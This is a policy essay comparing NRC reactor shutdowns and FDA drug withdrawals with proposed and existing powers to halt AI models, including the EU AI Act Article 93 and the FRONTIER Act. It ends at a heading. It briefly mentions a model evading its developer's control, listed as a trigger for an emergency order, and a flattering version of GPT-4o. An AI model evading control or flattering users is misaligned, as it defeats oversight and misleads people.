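An earthquake shakes a reactor's pipes sideways and up and down at the same time. In March 1979 the NRC learned that the engineering firm Stone & Webster had used a program that added the two resulting loads with their plus and minus signs. One load could therefore cancel the other, and a weak pipe could appear strong enough. Suppose the loads on a pipe are +10 and −8. The program would report a total of 2. Adding them without their signs gives 18, and the usual modern method, taking the square root of the sum of their squares, gives about 12.8.

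Denton (1979), who directed the NRC's reactor office, gave Surry 1's owner 48 hours to put the reactor into cold shutdown. He wrote that an earthquake might damage so many pipes that the backup safety systems could no longer be relied on. Before restarting the reactor, he required the owner to recalculate the loads on all the affected safety systems with a sound program, then fix any part that didn't meet the engineering code.

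No earthquake had damaged the plants. NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* put the chance of an earthquake exceeding their design limits at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, though such estimates could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The NRC thought this risk was enough to justify shutting the plants down because a single earthquake could both break the cooling system and disable the emergency system meant to replace it. It found the same kind of error at more than a dozen other plants but let most of them keep running, apparently because the error affected fewer of their pipes.

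That is a good precedent for acting on a well-understood fault before it hurts anyone. It also shows the advantage of setting a clear condition for restarting. Maine Yankee restarted first, after the problem there turned out to affect only 19 lines of piping. In a June letter to members of the public, Denton (1979) acknowledged that shutdowns could cause economic hardship and promised to avoid unnecessary delays.

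#### Three Mile Island Unit 1

Three Mile Island's Unit 1 reactor was shut down for refueling when Unit 2 partly melted down on March 28, 1979. On July 2, the NRC ordered the undamaged reactor to stay shut and planned to hold hearings before any restart. NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985) reports more than 155 days of hearings, 13 parties, and thousands of public comments.

The hearings covered equipment, emergency planning, and whether the company was competent and honest enough to run a reactor. New evidence repeatedly led to more investigations and reviews. Operators had cheated on licensing examinations, and a former operator alleged that staff had falsified leak records at Unit 2 before the accident.

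The NRC eventually separated the question of whether the hearing boards had decided every issue correctly, which could take years of appeals, from the question of whether the remaining doubts were serious enough to keep an emergency order in force. The NRC said the law required it to lift such an order once it had resolved the concerns that made the order urgent. It therefore allowed the TMI-1 reactor to restart while two management issues were still open. The vote was 4 to 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Approves TMI-1 Restart* (1985).

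Opponents appealed immediately, and a federal appeals court blocked the restart on June 7. The reactor remained shut until October 2, when the Supreme Court, in *Three Mile Island Alert, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985), refused to extend the block. Together, the emergency order and the court case kept a working reactor idle for more than six years.

An AI law should separate the same two decisions. A developer may have lied to a regulator about a model that engineers can make safe within a month. The regulator could let the model return while it continued to investigate the lie, unless it had to rely on the developer's word that the model was safe.

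#### Peach Bottom

On March 24, 1987, the NRC received a tip that control room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already down for refueling. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), staff had slept or been inattentive at various times for at least five months, and their managers knew or should have known. An NRC official testified that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators once dozed at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

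The agency's senior staff official issued the order, as an NRC meeting record shows, so it didn't need a vote by the commissioners. Before the plant could restart, the owner had to submit a comprehensive plan for obeying NRC requirements. *Nuclear Regulation*, a report on the restart by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the NRC had no criteria for what it or the owner should do after a shutdown. The NRC approved the owner's plan, inspected the plant several times and held public meetings before its commissioners voted 3 to 0 for a restart, two years after the order (Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

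The four reactors that the NRC cleared in 1979 restarted within about five months, whereas the two cases about management, Peach Bottom and Three Mile Island, took two and six years. Six plants are too few to prove a rule, and Three Mile Island was unusual. But the difference is plausible, because an inspector can check a pipe calculation but has to judge whether a company's management can be trusted. An AI regulator would face both kinds of problem. A filter that lets through one known attack is a specific technical fault, like the pipe calculations, while a developer that ignores its own safety tests has a management problem like Peach Bottom's.

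#### Davis-Besse

In early 2001, inspections at a plant in South Carolina found large cracks in tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container around the fuel. The NRC asked owners of similar plants to inspect the tubes by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

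NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the reactor. In *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, Travers (2001) told the commissioners on November 21, 2001, that the staff intended to make the order effective immediately. The agency and the company instead compromised on a mid-February shutdown.

After the shutdown, the company found the cracked tubes that NRC staff had expected, along with a pineapple-sized hole in the six-inch steel lid that they hadn't expected. Boric acid leaking from the tubes had eaten through the lid down to a thin stainless steel lining, which was never meant to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had failed, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and a meltdown would have been likely if the backup systems had failed too, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

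GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant. The staff borrowed guidance for changes to a license and relied on a badly flawed risk estimate. Even that estimate put the risk above the level the NRC generally accepted. The staff also believed they needed direct proof of a leak, which they could get only by shutting down the reactor and inspecting it, a problem GAO called a Catch-22. The staff seem to have set a higher standard than the regulation, which requires adequate evidence and allows an order based on a potentially hazardous condition.

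The NRC's inspector general also concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, according to the trade publication ENR. Replying for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) wrote that one finding was partly correct and the rest were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

The six extra weeks of operation probably mattered less than the several years before them, when the corrosion was growing and the NRC rated the company a good performer. In 2000, an inspector stationed at the plant was shown rust and acid deposits on the lid. The NRC told GAO that it already had enough guidance for shutdown decisions, which is hard to accept after this case.

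### Revocations are very rare

There seems to be no official count of revoked reactor licenses, and the number for working power reactors may well be zero. None of the cases above ended in revocation.

Forced shutdowns are also rare. GAO counted only one enforcement order to shut an operating power plant in the NRC's first 28 years, the Peach Bottom order. GAO must have used a narrow definition. Its count omits the March 1979 orders, perhaps because they concerned a design error and not misconduct. It also omits a July 1983 order for five more reactors to shut within 30 days to have their pipes checked for cracks. NZPA's *N-reactors must close* reported that the owners had refused to shut them voluntarily.

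The power can be useful even when the commission rarely uses it, because owners often act before an order arrives. Beaver Valley's owner stopped the reactor four days before the March 1979 order, and FirstEnergy agreed to its February shutdown date while a draft order existed. A shut reactor earns nothing, so its owner has a strong reason to fix it. Revocation would add little pressure and could make things worse by leaving a bankrupt company in charge of radioactive fuel.

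### A license to keep the fuel

Nuclear fuel gives off heat and radiation long after a reactor stops, so somebody must cool and guard it. The NRC's shutdown orders therefore stop operation without ending the owner's other duties. When an owner permanently closes a reactor, the license no longer permits operation but still allows the owner to possess the fuel and dismantle the plant. The owner must keep following the safety and security rules until the NRC terminates the license.

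An AI law could use the same arrangement. A developer that loses permission to run a model still has the weights, and an outright revocation could leave it with no license conditions for protecting them. A possession license would forbid ordinary use but require the developer to secure the weights, report any theft and admit inspectors. It could also allow the supervised tests needed to repair the model.

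The reason for possessing a model would be different. Nobody can make spent fuel disappear, so somebody has to hold it for a very long time. A developer can erase model weights in minutes, and the weights do no harm while they sit unused on a disk. A regulator could therefore choose whether to issue a possession license for a model, based on the arguments for and against deletion.

### When the government runs the plant

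After revoking a license, the NRC may immediately "retake possession" of the holder's special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The wording dates from 1954, when the government still owned all such material, including what companies used. An AI developer's weights have never belonged to the government, so an AI law could not simply copy this provision.

In cases of "extreme importance" to national defense or public health and safety, Section 186 lets the NRC recapture nuclear material, or enter the plant and run it, before the usual administrative procedures.

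Under Section 188, the NRC can order the government to take possession of a plant whose license has been revoked and operate it, if it finds that "public convenience and necessity" or the government's own nuclear production program requires the plant to keep running. The NRC must first consult the state or federal agency that regulates the plant. The government can run the plant for as long as the need lasts, or until somebody has a new license.

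Both sections require "just compensation" for the use of the facility, but not for the loss of the license. The government has apparently never run a commercial reactor under either section, so nobody knows how well they would work.

The idea behind section 188 is attractive for AI because it would let the government punish a company without cutting off its customers. Suppose a developer has repeatedly deceived its regulator, but its model is sound and hospitals use it every day. The government could remove the developer and let someone else run the model for a limited period. Finding a new operator might be easier than finding a new reactor crew, because cloud companies already run copies of some developers' models. But they may not know how to retrain the model or repair its filters, so the government would probably still need some of the developer's engineers.

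Temporary operation makes no sense if the model itself is dangerous. An AI law would also need tighter limits than "public convenience and necessity", or a government could revoke a license in order to get a powerful model for itself.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Reactors are much easier to supervise than models. GAO counted 104 licensed reactors at 65 sites in 2004, with NRC inspectors based at every operating plant. The NRC had about 2,900 employees, or 28 per reactor, although they also regulated other uses of nuclear material. Most of its $626 million budget came from fees on the companies it regulated, and an AI regulator could raise money the same way.

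A reactor can't move, and an inspector can see whether it is running. The huge data centers that train frontier models are somewhat similar, since they are also few, fixed and hard to hide. But a finished model can run on a small part of one data center, where an inspector looking at the machines couldn't tell it from any other program. To check that a suspended model was off, inspectors would need access to the operator's records and software.

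Even close inspection can fail. The NRC missed the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse even though it had inspectors at the plant, detailed technical standards and decades of experience with boric acid. An AI regulator would start with fewer inspectors on site, less detailed standards and less experience.

The largest difference between nuclear fuel and model weights is that people can copy weights. Removing a plant's fuel stops the plant, but seizing a developer's weights removes only the copies that the government finds. The NRC's powers are therefore a reasonable guide for a hosted model whose weights have stayed secure, but a poor one for an open-weight model.

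An AI regulator would also have one advantage over the NRC, because AI models can be copied. At Davis-Besse, inspectors had to stop the reactor to examine the tubes, so every inspection cost the owner money and the NRC hesitated to demand one. Inspectors can test a copy of an AI model while the original keeps serving customers. A regulator that suspects a fault could order those tests first, and would have less excuse for waiting for proof.

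## How the FDA takes drugs off the market

Drug trials involve far fewer people than eventually take the drug, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often learns about rare harms only after approval. By the time anyone notices a serious side effect, the drug is usually in pharmacies and homes across the country. An AI regulator would have much the same problem with deployed models.

### Request, hearing or suspension

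The FDA usually starts by telling a drug's maker that a problem is serious enough to justify removing the drug, and asking the maker to stop selling it and give up the right to a hearing. Its regulations allow this (eCFR, *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*). If the maker agrees, the FDA withdraws its approval and publishes a summary of both sides' reasons.

If the maker refuses, the FDA can withdraw approval under 21 U.S.C. 355(e) after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. (Withdrawing approval is drug law's equivalent of revoking a license.) It can do so if the drug is unsafe, if there is no longer substantial evidence that it works, or if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. It can also withdraw approval if new evidence means that the drug is "not shown to be safe". This is easier than proving the drug dangerous,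 because the FDA only has to undermine the evidence on which it approved the drug.

The maker can keep selling the drug until the proceedings end (Morgan Lewis, *Vaccine Suspension*, 2025). The maker then has 60 days to appeal to a federal court. Under the statute (govinfo), an appeal doesn't pause the withdrawal unless the court orders it.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees the FDA, can suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The maker then gets an expedited hearing. Congress barred the Secretary from delegating this decision. The suspension also covers generic copies of the drug, under a separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations.

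Suspending the license of a vaccine or other biologic (a medicine made from living material) is easier than suspending the approval of a drug such as a diabetes pill. A cabinet member must sign the order for the pill. To suspend a biologic's license, the FDA commissioner needs reasonable grounds to believe that a basis for revocation exists and that it creates a danger to health. The commissioner has delegated this power to the head of the FDA's biologics center, who is two levels below the cabinet member.

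### Phenformin

About 385,000 Americans took the diabetes pill phenformin in 1977. The drug could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the patients who developed it. In October 1976, an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended removing phenformin from the market. In April 1977, the Health Research Group, a consumer organization, petitioned the Secretary to suspend it, and in May the FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings.

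The Secretary suspended approval on July 25, 1977. He had considered five things:

1. how severe the harm could be while the ordinary proceedings continued
2. how likely that harm was
3. what immediate removal would do to patients already taking the drug
4. whether the ordinary proceedings would probably end in withdrawal anyway
5. whether anything else could protect the public

FDA staff estimated that phenformin was killing between 4 and 60 patients a month, and that the ordinary proceedings could take another six to twelve months. The makers argued that new warnings on the label would reduce the deaths, but the Secretary didn't expect the warnings to work quickly enough.

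Seven doctors and six patients sued, arguing that there was no emergency because much of the data had been available for a long time. In a *Memorandum and Order*, Judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension. He accepted that a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the ordinary proceedings was enough to make a hazard imminent, and rejected the idea that it had to be a crisis. Under this definition, the longer the ordinary proceedings take, the more hazards justify an emergency order.

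The final withdrawal of phenformin came in November 1978, more than a year after general sales stopped. If the FDA's estimate was right, leaving the drug on sale until then would have killed very roughly 50 to 750 people.

When the Secretary suspended phenformin, he gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments, so sales did not end until six months after the petition. He also planned a limited supply for the few patients who needed the drug despite its risks. The judge considered both arrangements reasonable.

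Phenformin seems to be the only drug ever removed under this power. James Lind Library's *The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program* calls it the "first and only" one. In the 1980s a later Secretary, Margaret Heckler, declined to use the power against the painkiller phenylbutazone. According to Pink Sheet's *PHENYLBUTAZONEOXYPHENBUTAZONE LABELING REVISIONS REQUESTED BY HECKLER*, she compared the drug's death rate from two blood disorders with the rates in the phenformin decision and found it below the unacceptable range.

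### Ixchiq

Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. It contains a live, weakened form of the virus. The FDA licensed it in November 2023 through accelerated approval, which lets a maker sell a product based on early evidence (here, antibodies in the blood) while running studies to confirm that it works.

In May 2025 US health agencies recommended a pause in giving Valneva's vaccine to people aged 60 and over because of reports of serious reactions. The FDA lifted the pause on August 6 and strengthened the warnings, but on August 22 it suspended Valneva's license to sell the vaccine, according to an FDA update (2025). In the meantime, FDA staff had found four more serious reports, all from abroad, including one about a 55-year-old man with symptoms resembling meningitis or encephalitis. The day before the suspension, the FDA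 asked Valneva whether it would stop distributing the vaccine, and Valneva didn't say it would.

The overall record was a better argument for the suspension than the four reports, which seem a weak reason for reversing a decision only 16 days old. Prasad, who headed the biologics center, counted 32 serious cases, including three deaths, among about 53,000 doses worldwide in *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*. Five patients tested positive for the vaccine's own strain of the virus, so the vaccine had almost certainly made them ill. Prasad also cited FDA calculations comparing the hospital stays the vaccine would prevent with the serious reactions it would cause in an outbreak as bad as the one on the island of La Réunion in 2025.

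The answer depends heavily on how one counts reactions. The last column below shows the serious cases in Prasad's memo divided by the doses given to each age group. All figures are per 100,000 doses.

| Traveler | Hospital stays prevented | Serious reactions, FDA's assumption | Serious reactions actually reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, up to four weeks | 7 | 485 | 21 |
| 65 or over, up to four weeks | 37 | 250 | 136 |
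| Under 65, six months | 41 | 485 | 21 |
| 65 or over, six months | 220 | 250 | 136 |

For a short trip, the vaccine does more harm than good in both columns. For six months in an outbreak, it does more harm than good under the FDA's assumption, but more good than harm based on the reported cases. Neither column is clearly right, because doctors don't report every reaction and some reported illnesses have other causes. The FDA's calculation also assumed that the vaccine was 97% effective, which nobody had confirmed.

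Other regulators were divided. The United Kingdom revoked its authorization in October 2026 after reviewing older safety data, while the European Union and Canada kept theirs with updated product information, according to Valneva (2026). The company, which has a commercial interest in the vaccine, adds that Brazil has vaccinated more than 61,000 people without finding new safety concerns.

In its suspension letter, the FDA (2025) told Valneva to stop shipping, notify distributors it had supplied in the previous 60 days, and hand over its delivery records. The agency warned of criminal penalties but didn't order anyone to recall doses from clinics.

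Valneva (2026) announced in January that it was giving up the US license, and the FDA revoked it ten days later. FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation* (2026) also released the company from eight required studies, including a trial with at least 10,000 vaccinated people to measure severe reactions. That research could have shown whether the suspension was right. An AI law could avoid losing such evidence by keeping the duty to investigate a fault in force after the license ends.

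### Elevidys and the power of a request

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Patients receive it once, and doctors can't remove it afterward. On July 18, 2025, after three patients had died, apparently from liver failure, the FDA asked the drug's maker, Sarepta, to stop all shipments. The FDA announced the same day that Sarepta had refused. Sarepta's *Duchenne Community Letter 7.18.2025* (2025) objected that one of the patients had received an experimental therapy for another disease, at a different dose. The FDA counted that death because both products use the same type of virus to carry a gene into the body.

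Three days later Sarepta (2025) gave in and announced a pause in all US shipments. BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* reports that the company wanted to preserve a good working relationship with the agency. By July 30 Sarepta had resumed shipments for patients who could walk, on the FDA's recommendation. AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) reports that investigators had by then concluded that the therapy didn't cause the recent death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. Shipments for other patients stayed on hold, and in November the FDA limited the approved use to patients who can walk.

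Sarepta needed other things from the FDA, which helps explain its reversal. The two were negotiating a new label for Elevidys. On the day of its request, the FDA also halted trials of the company's related therapies and revoked a designation meant to ease approval of future ones. Other drug makers have reasons to comply too. Patients harmed after a public warning are more likely to sue, and doctors may stop prescribing the drug anyway.

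Requests are fast because the FDA doesn't have to make formal findings or hold a hearing. For the same reason, a company that complies with an unreasonable request has little to challenge in court. Officials also tried a request first with Fable 5. Anthropic had no collection of products awaiting Commerce Department approval, which may be one reason officials soon resorted to an order.

### Vioxx, Avastin and Makena

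Merck voluntarily stopped selling Vioxx, a popular painkiller, on September 30, 2004. About a week earlier, it had learned that a trial had found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug as among those taking a placebo. But a study published in 2000 had already found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with an older painkiller.

David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and his colleagues first estimated that Vioxx had caused about 28,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. They later estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. The totals differ so much partly because nobody can identify which patients would have been healthy without the drug, so researchers have to multiply an uncertain extra risk by millions of users.

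The FDA can also withdraw approval for a single use. It gave the cancer drug Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008, after a trial suggested that the drug slowed the disease. Later trials found a smaller effect and no evidence that patients lived longer, and the side effects included dangerous bleeding. The FDA proposed withdrawing the breast cancer approval in December 2010, held a two-day hearing the next June, and withdrew the approval in November 2011. Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers. Doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer, though patients found it harder to get some insurers to pay.

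Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, took much longer. A large trial published in 2019 found no benefit, and the FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The maker fought the proposal, the hearing wasn't held until October 2022, and the final decision came in April 2023. Women kept receiving the drug, which apparently didn't work, for two and a half years after the FDA proposed withdrawing it.

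Congress shortened the procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals in December 2022. The FDA no longer has to hold a formal hearing, but it must still give its reasons, offer the maker a meeting and a written appeal, and take public comments. It must also consult an advisory committee if the maker asks and no committee has considered the issue. Prasad planned to use this procedure for Ixchiq before Valneva gave up the license.

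| Product | How it ended | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenformin | Suspension by the Secretary | Petition to end of general sales | 6 months |
| Vioxx | Voluntary withdrawal | Trial result to end of sales | About a week |
| Avastin, for breast cancer | Withdrawal of one use after a hearing | FDA proposal to decision | 11 months |
| Makena | Withdrawal of approval after a hearing | FDA proposal to decision | 30 months |
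| Elevidys | Temporary voluntary pause | FDA request to start of pause | 4 days |
| Ixchiq | Suspension by the center director | FDA request to suspension | 1 day |

These periods leave out the time before anyone decided to act, which can be much longer. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied products that countries withdrew between 1953 and 2013. The median delay between the first report of the side effect and the first withdrawal in any country was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide.

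*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), an earlier study of 95 drugs, found that for 47% of those launched after 1950, no country withdrew the drug until more than two years after the first reported death. Deaths were reported sooner with newer drugs, but the time between the first reported death and withdrawal didn't consistently shorten.

These delays look worse in hindsight than they were, because the studies cover only drugs that were eventually withdrawn and leave out those for which an alarming first report turned out to be a coincidence. A regulator that acted on every first report would remove many good drugs, but several years is still a long time to find out which reports matter.

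### Recalls

The FDA can order recalls of medical devices and biologics that pose a serious danger. Since 2018 it has had a similar power over controlled substances such as opioids. For most other drugs, it can only ask the maker to recall the drug, warn the public, or go to court to have it seized. The power to recall devices already covers some AI, such as programs that help doctors read scans.

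The FDA sorts recalls by danger. A Class I product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. A Class II product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or has only a remote chance of causing serious harm. A Class III product is unlikely to harm anyone. The danger also affects whether the recall stops at wholesalers or extends to pharmacies or patients.

The company then does effectiveness checks, contacting customers to confirm that they received the notice and acted on it. The strictest level covers every customer in the scope of the recall, and lower levels cover a sample, sometimes only 2%. FDA staff may also do their own checks.

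An AI developer that made the same checks could truthfully report that every known customer had complied while tens of thousands of downloaded copies kept working. Its report should therefore estimate how many copies it can't trace.

### What carries over to AI

After a drug is released, its maker has to keep records and report harmful reactions, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the maker repeatedly or deliberately fails to do so. An AI law could copy these provisions almost word for word.

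Knowing which harms to count would be harder. Doctors could trace some Ixchiq reactions to the vaccine because laboratories found the vaccine's strain in patients. Vioxx caused heart attacks that looked like any others, so researchers needed trials to detect the increase. Many AI harms resemble the Vioxx case. A phishing email written with a model's help looks like any other phishing email, and the victim usually doesn't know whether the criminal used a model, or which one. The developer of a hosted model can search its logs for misuse, but nobody has logs for downloaded copies.

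Drug harms also fall mainly on the people who take the drug, and the FDA can compare the number of harms with the number of doses. But a hacker may use an AI model to harm a hospital that has never used it. For the gravest dangers, such as help in making a biological weapon, a regulator would have to act on tests of what the model can do before there were victims to count, as the NRC acted on pipe calculations without waiting for an earthquake.

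Withdrawing approval for a single use would suit AI when the user is an institution that answers to a regulator, such as a hospital. It wouldn't stop hacking, because attackers don't disclose what they are using the model for.

The most useful part of the FDA's system to borrow for AI is a burden of proof that everyone knows in advance. A drug maker has to show that its product is safe and effective for a stated use, and can lose approval when new evidence undermines that case. A reader commenting on Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* complained that the Fable 5 order was a recall power without the approval process. A general-purpose model is harder to approve than a drug because it has no single intended use, but a law could still name the tests it has to pass.

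The Secretary's five questions about phenformin would make a good test for an emergency order. Officials applying them to Fable 5 would have had to estimate the harm that would occur during a normal review, consider what customers would lose, and explain why a better filter wouldn't be enough. The rule on generic copies is also a useful precedent. But fine-tuning can add or remove a dangerous ability, so makers of derived models should have a chance to show that theirs lack the fault.

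The comparison with drugs is weakest once people have the product, because downloaded weights don't run out or expire as pills do. Even a poor drug recall eventually succeeds, since patients use up their pills and the remaining stock expires within a few years.

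## Laws and bills that would let a government stop an AI model

A government with no AI license to revoke needs another legal power to stop a model. The European Commission has had such a power since August 2026. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would give one to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give one to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would leave the decision to stop a model to a federal judge. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would have the NSA review models before release. None of these bills had become law by December 1, 2026.

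| Instrument | Who decides | Trigger | What it can stop | For how long | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Supply in the EU, and use of copies already supplied | No limit stated | The model's provider |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Development, release and internal use | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | The developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them |
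| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident that has already happened | Some or all use of a model | No limit stated | Companies that run a very large model, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Nearly the same as in the FRONTIER Act | Release and use | Not reported | AI developers |
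| American AI Security Act (bill) | NSA | A planned release or major change | The release | Up to 60 days of review, then generally until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations | Developers of covered models |

### The European Union's power

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall much as ordinary product law does. Withdrawal is any measure meant to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure meant to get a system back from its "deployers", take it out of service or disable it. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional purposes, so a recall in this sense wouldn't cover a hobbyist's downloaded copy.

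These definitions apply to AI systems, meaning finished products, and the Act doesn't define the terms separately for models. But Article 93 lets the Commission, the EU's executive, act on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

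Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if a formal evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". That condition doesn't apply to withdrawing or recalling a model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". EU law generally requires officials to act proportionately, so the Commission would still have to justify a recall, but developers can't tell from the article what would lead to one.

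The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Many cases will probably end this way, for the same reason that drug companies often agree to the FDA's requests.

The Commission has been able to use Article 93 since August 2, 2026, a year after the duties for new models began. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The power is only four months old, and there seems to be no public case of the Commission using it to ask anyone to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If it did, the developer could comply by blocking European customers and keep the model running elsewhere. Article 93 also doesn't mention training a model or using it only inside the company.

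### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American text is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in July 2026. Its emergency power covers any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers wouldn't need a license, because the bill's only licenses are for the independent organizations that would assess the largest developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, an organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

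#### The finding

To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce must find that its development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

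- give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The threshold is high, and the single-incident rule makes it harder to meet. If criminals used a model to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people, the losses would total $2 billion, but none of the thefts would come near the threshold if each counted as a separate incident. The emotional harm that OpenAI worried its flattering version of GPT-4o could cause wouldn't count either, however many people it affected.

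The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which requires the risk to be near but not the disaster itself. A model that could foreseeably help cause a disaster in three years arguably presents a risk today. A court might read the definition more strictly, but a Secretary who wants to punish a company for other reasons could abuse it. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement.

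#### Provisional and final orders

In an emergency, the Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait, but must explain why in writing. The order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another on substantially the same facts.

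A final order requires the full written finding and lasts up to 90 days. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the danger, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. A model could therefore stay off for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify the shutdown again.

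Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and, if the developer could remove the danger, how to do so. The Secretary must lift the order when the developer meets those conditions or the danger has passed. These requirements would correct one of the worst features of the June 12 letter, which gave Anthropic no standard to meet.

The Secretary can also restrict part of a model's use, such as access by certain people or through certain channels, or allow the model to run only with specified safeguards. But an order can cover only development, deployment and internal use. Under the bill, storing a model can create a catastrophic risk, presumably because someone could steal it, but storage isn't among the activities that the Secretary can suspend. The Secretary could require better security as a condition of using the model, but apparently couldn't order the developer to delete it.

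#### Copies, modified models and derived models

An order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors. It also binds anyone else who knows about the order and acts with them in the restricted activity. That should include a cloud firm that sells access to the model under a contract with the developer.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers every model made by modifying the original's weights, including by fine-tuning the original, compressing it, or merging it with another model. The order covers a model trained on the original's outputs only if someone develops it after the developer receives the order and those outputs made up a substantial part of its training.

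An order can cover a model without binding everyone who uses it. If someone downloaded a model's weights last year and fine-tuned them, the order would cover their version. But a person who has no dealings with the developer probably isn't acting with the developer, and so could lawfully keep using the model. An order could still stop the developer from posting more weights, since the bill defines deployment to include making a model available for copying.

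#### The only federal route

The bill would make these orders the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an agency restricted a model for that reason in any other way, its action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

The clause would prevent some improvised shutdowns, but perhaps not another like the one in June, because it applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. Lutnick gave no reason in his letter and later wrote about the risk of diversion. Commerce could say that it was protecting technology from foreign military users, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason. The FTC could also still order a company to delete a model trained on unlawful data, since that order would not be based on catastrophic risk.

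The clause also conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the clause, no other law can be read to authorize such a restriction unless it expressly refers to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a developer could challenge a Homeland Security order by arguing that only Commerce could issue it.

#### Who decides on release

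In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that developers would still decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits outweigh its risks, even though they have a strong incentive to release it. ARI credits the bill for letting the government halt deployment afterward. The bill would also require the government to set minimum standards for developers' safety plans and the largest developers to get outside assessments. But halting deployment would do little about a model whose weights the developer posted on the first day.

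ARI also complains that the bill would override state laws at once, while the market for independent assessors would take years to develop. The bill would apparently override any state law on catastrophic risk that requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. It would not create a federal license to replace these state requirements.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

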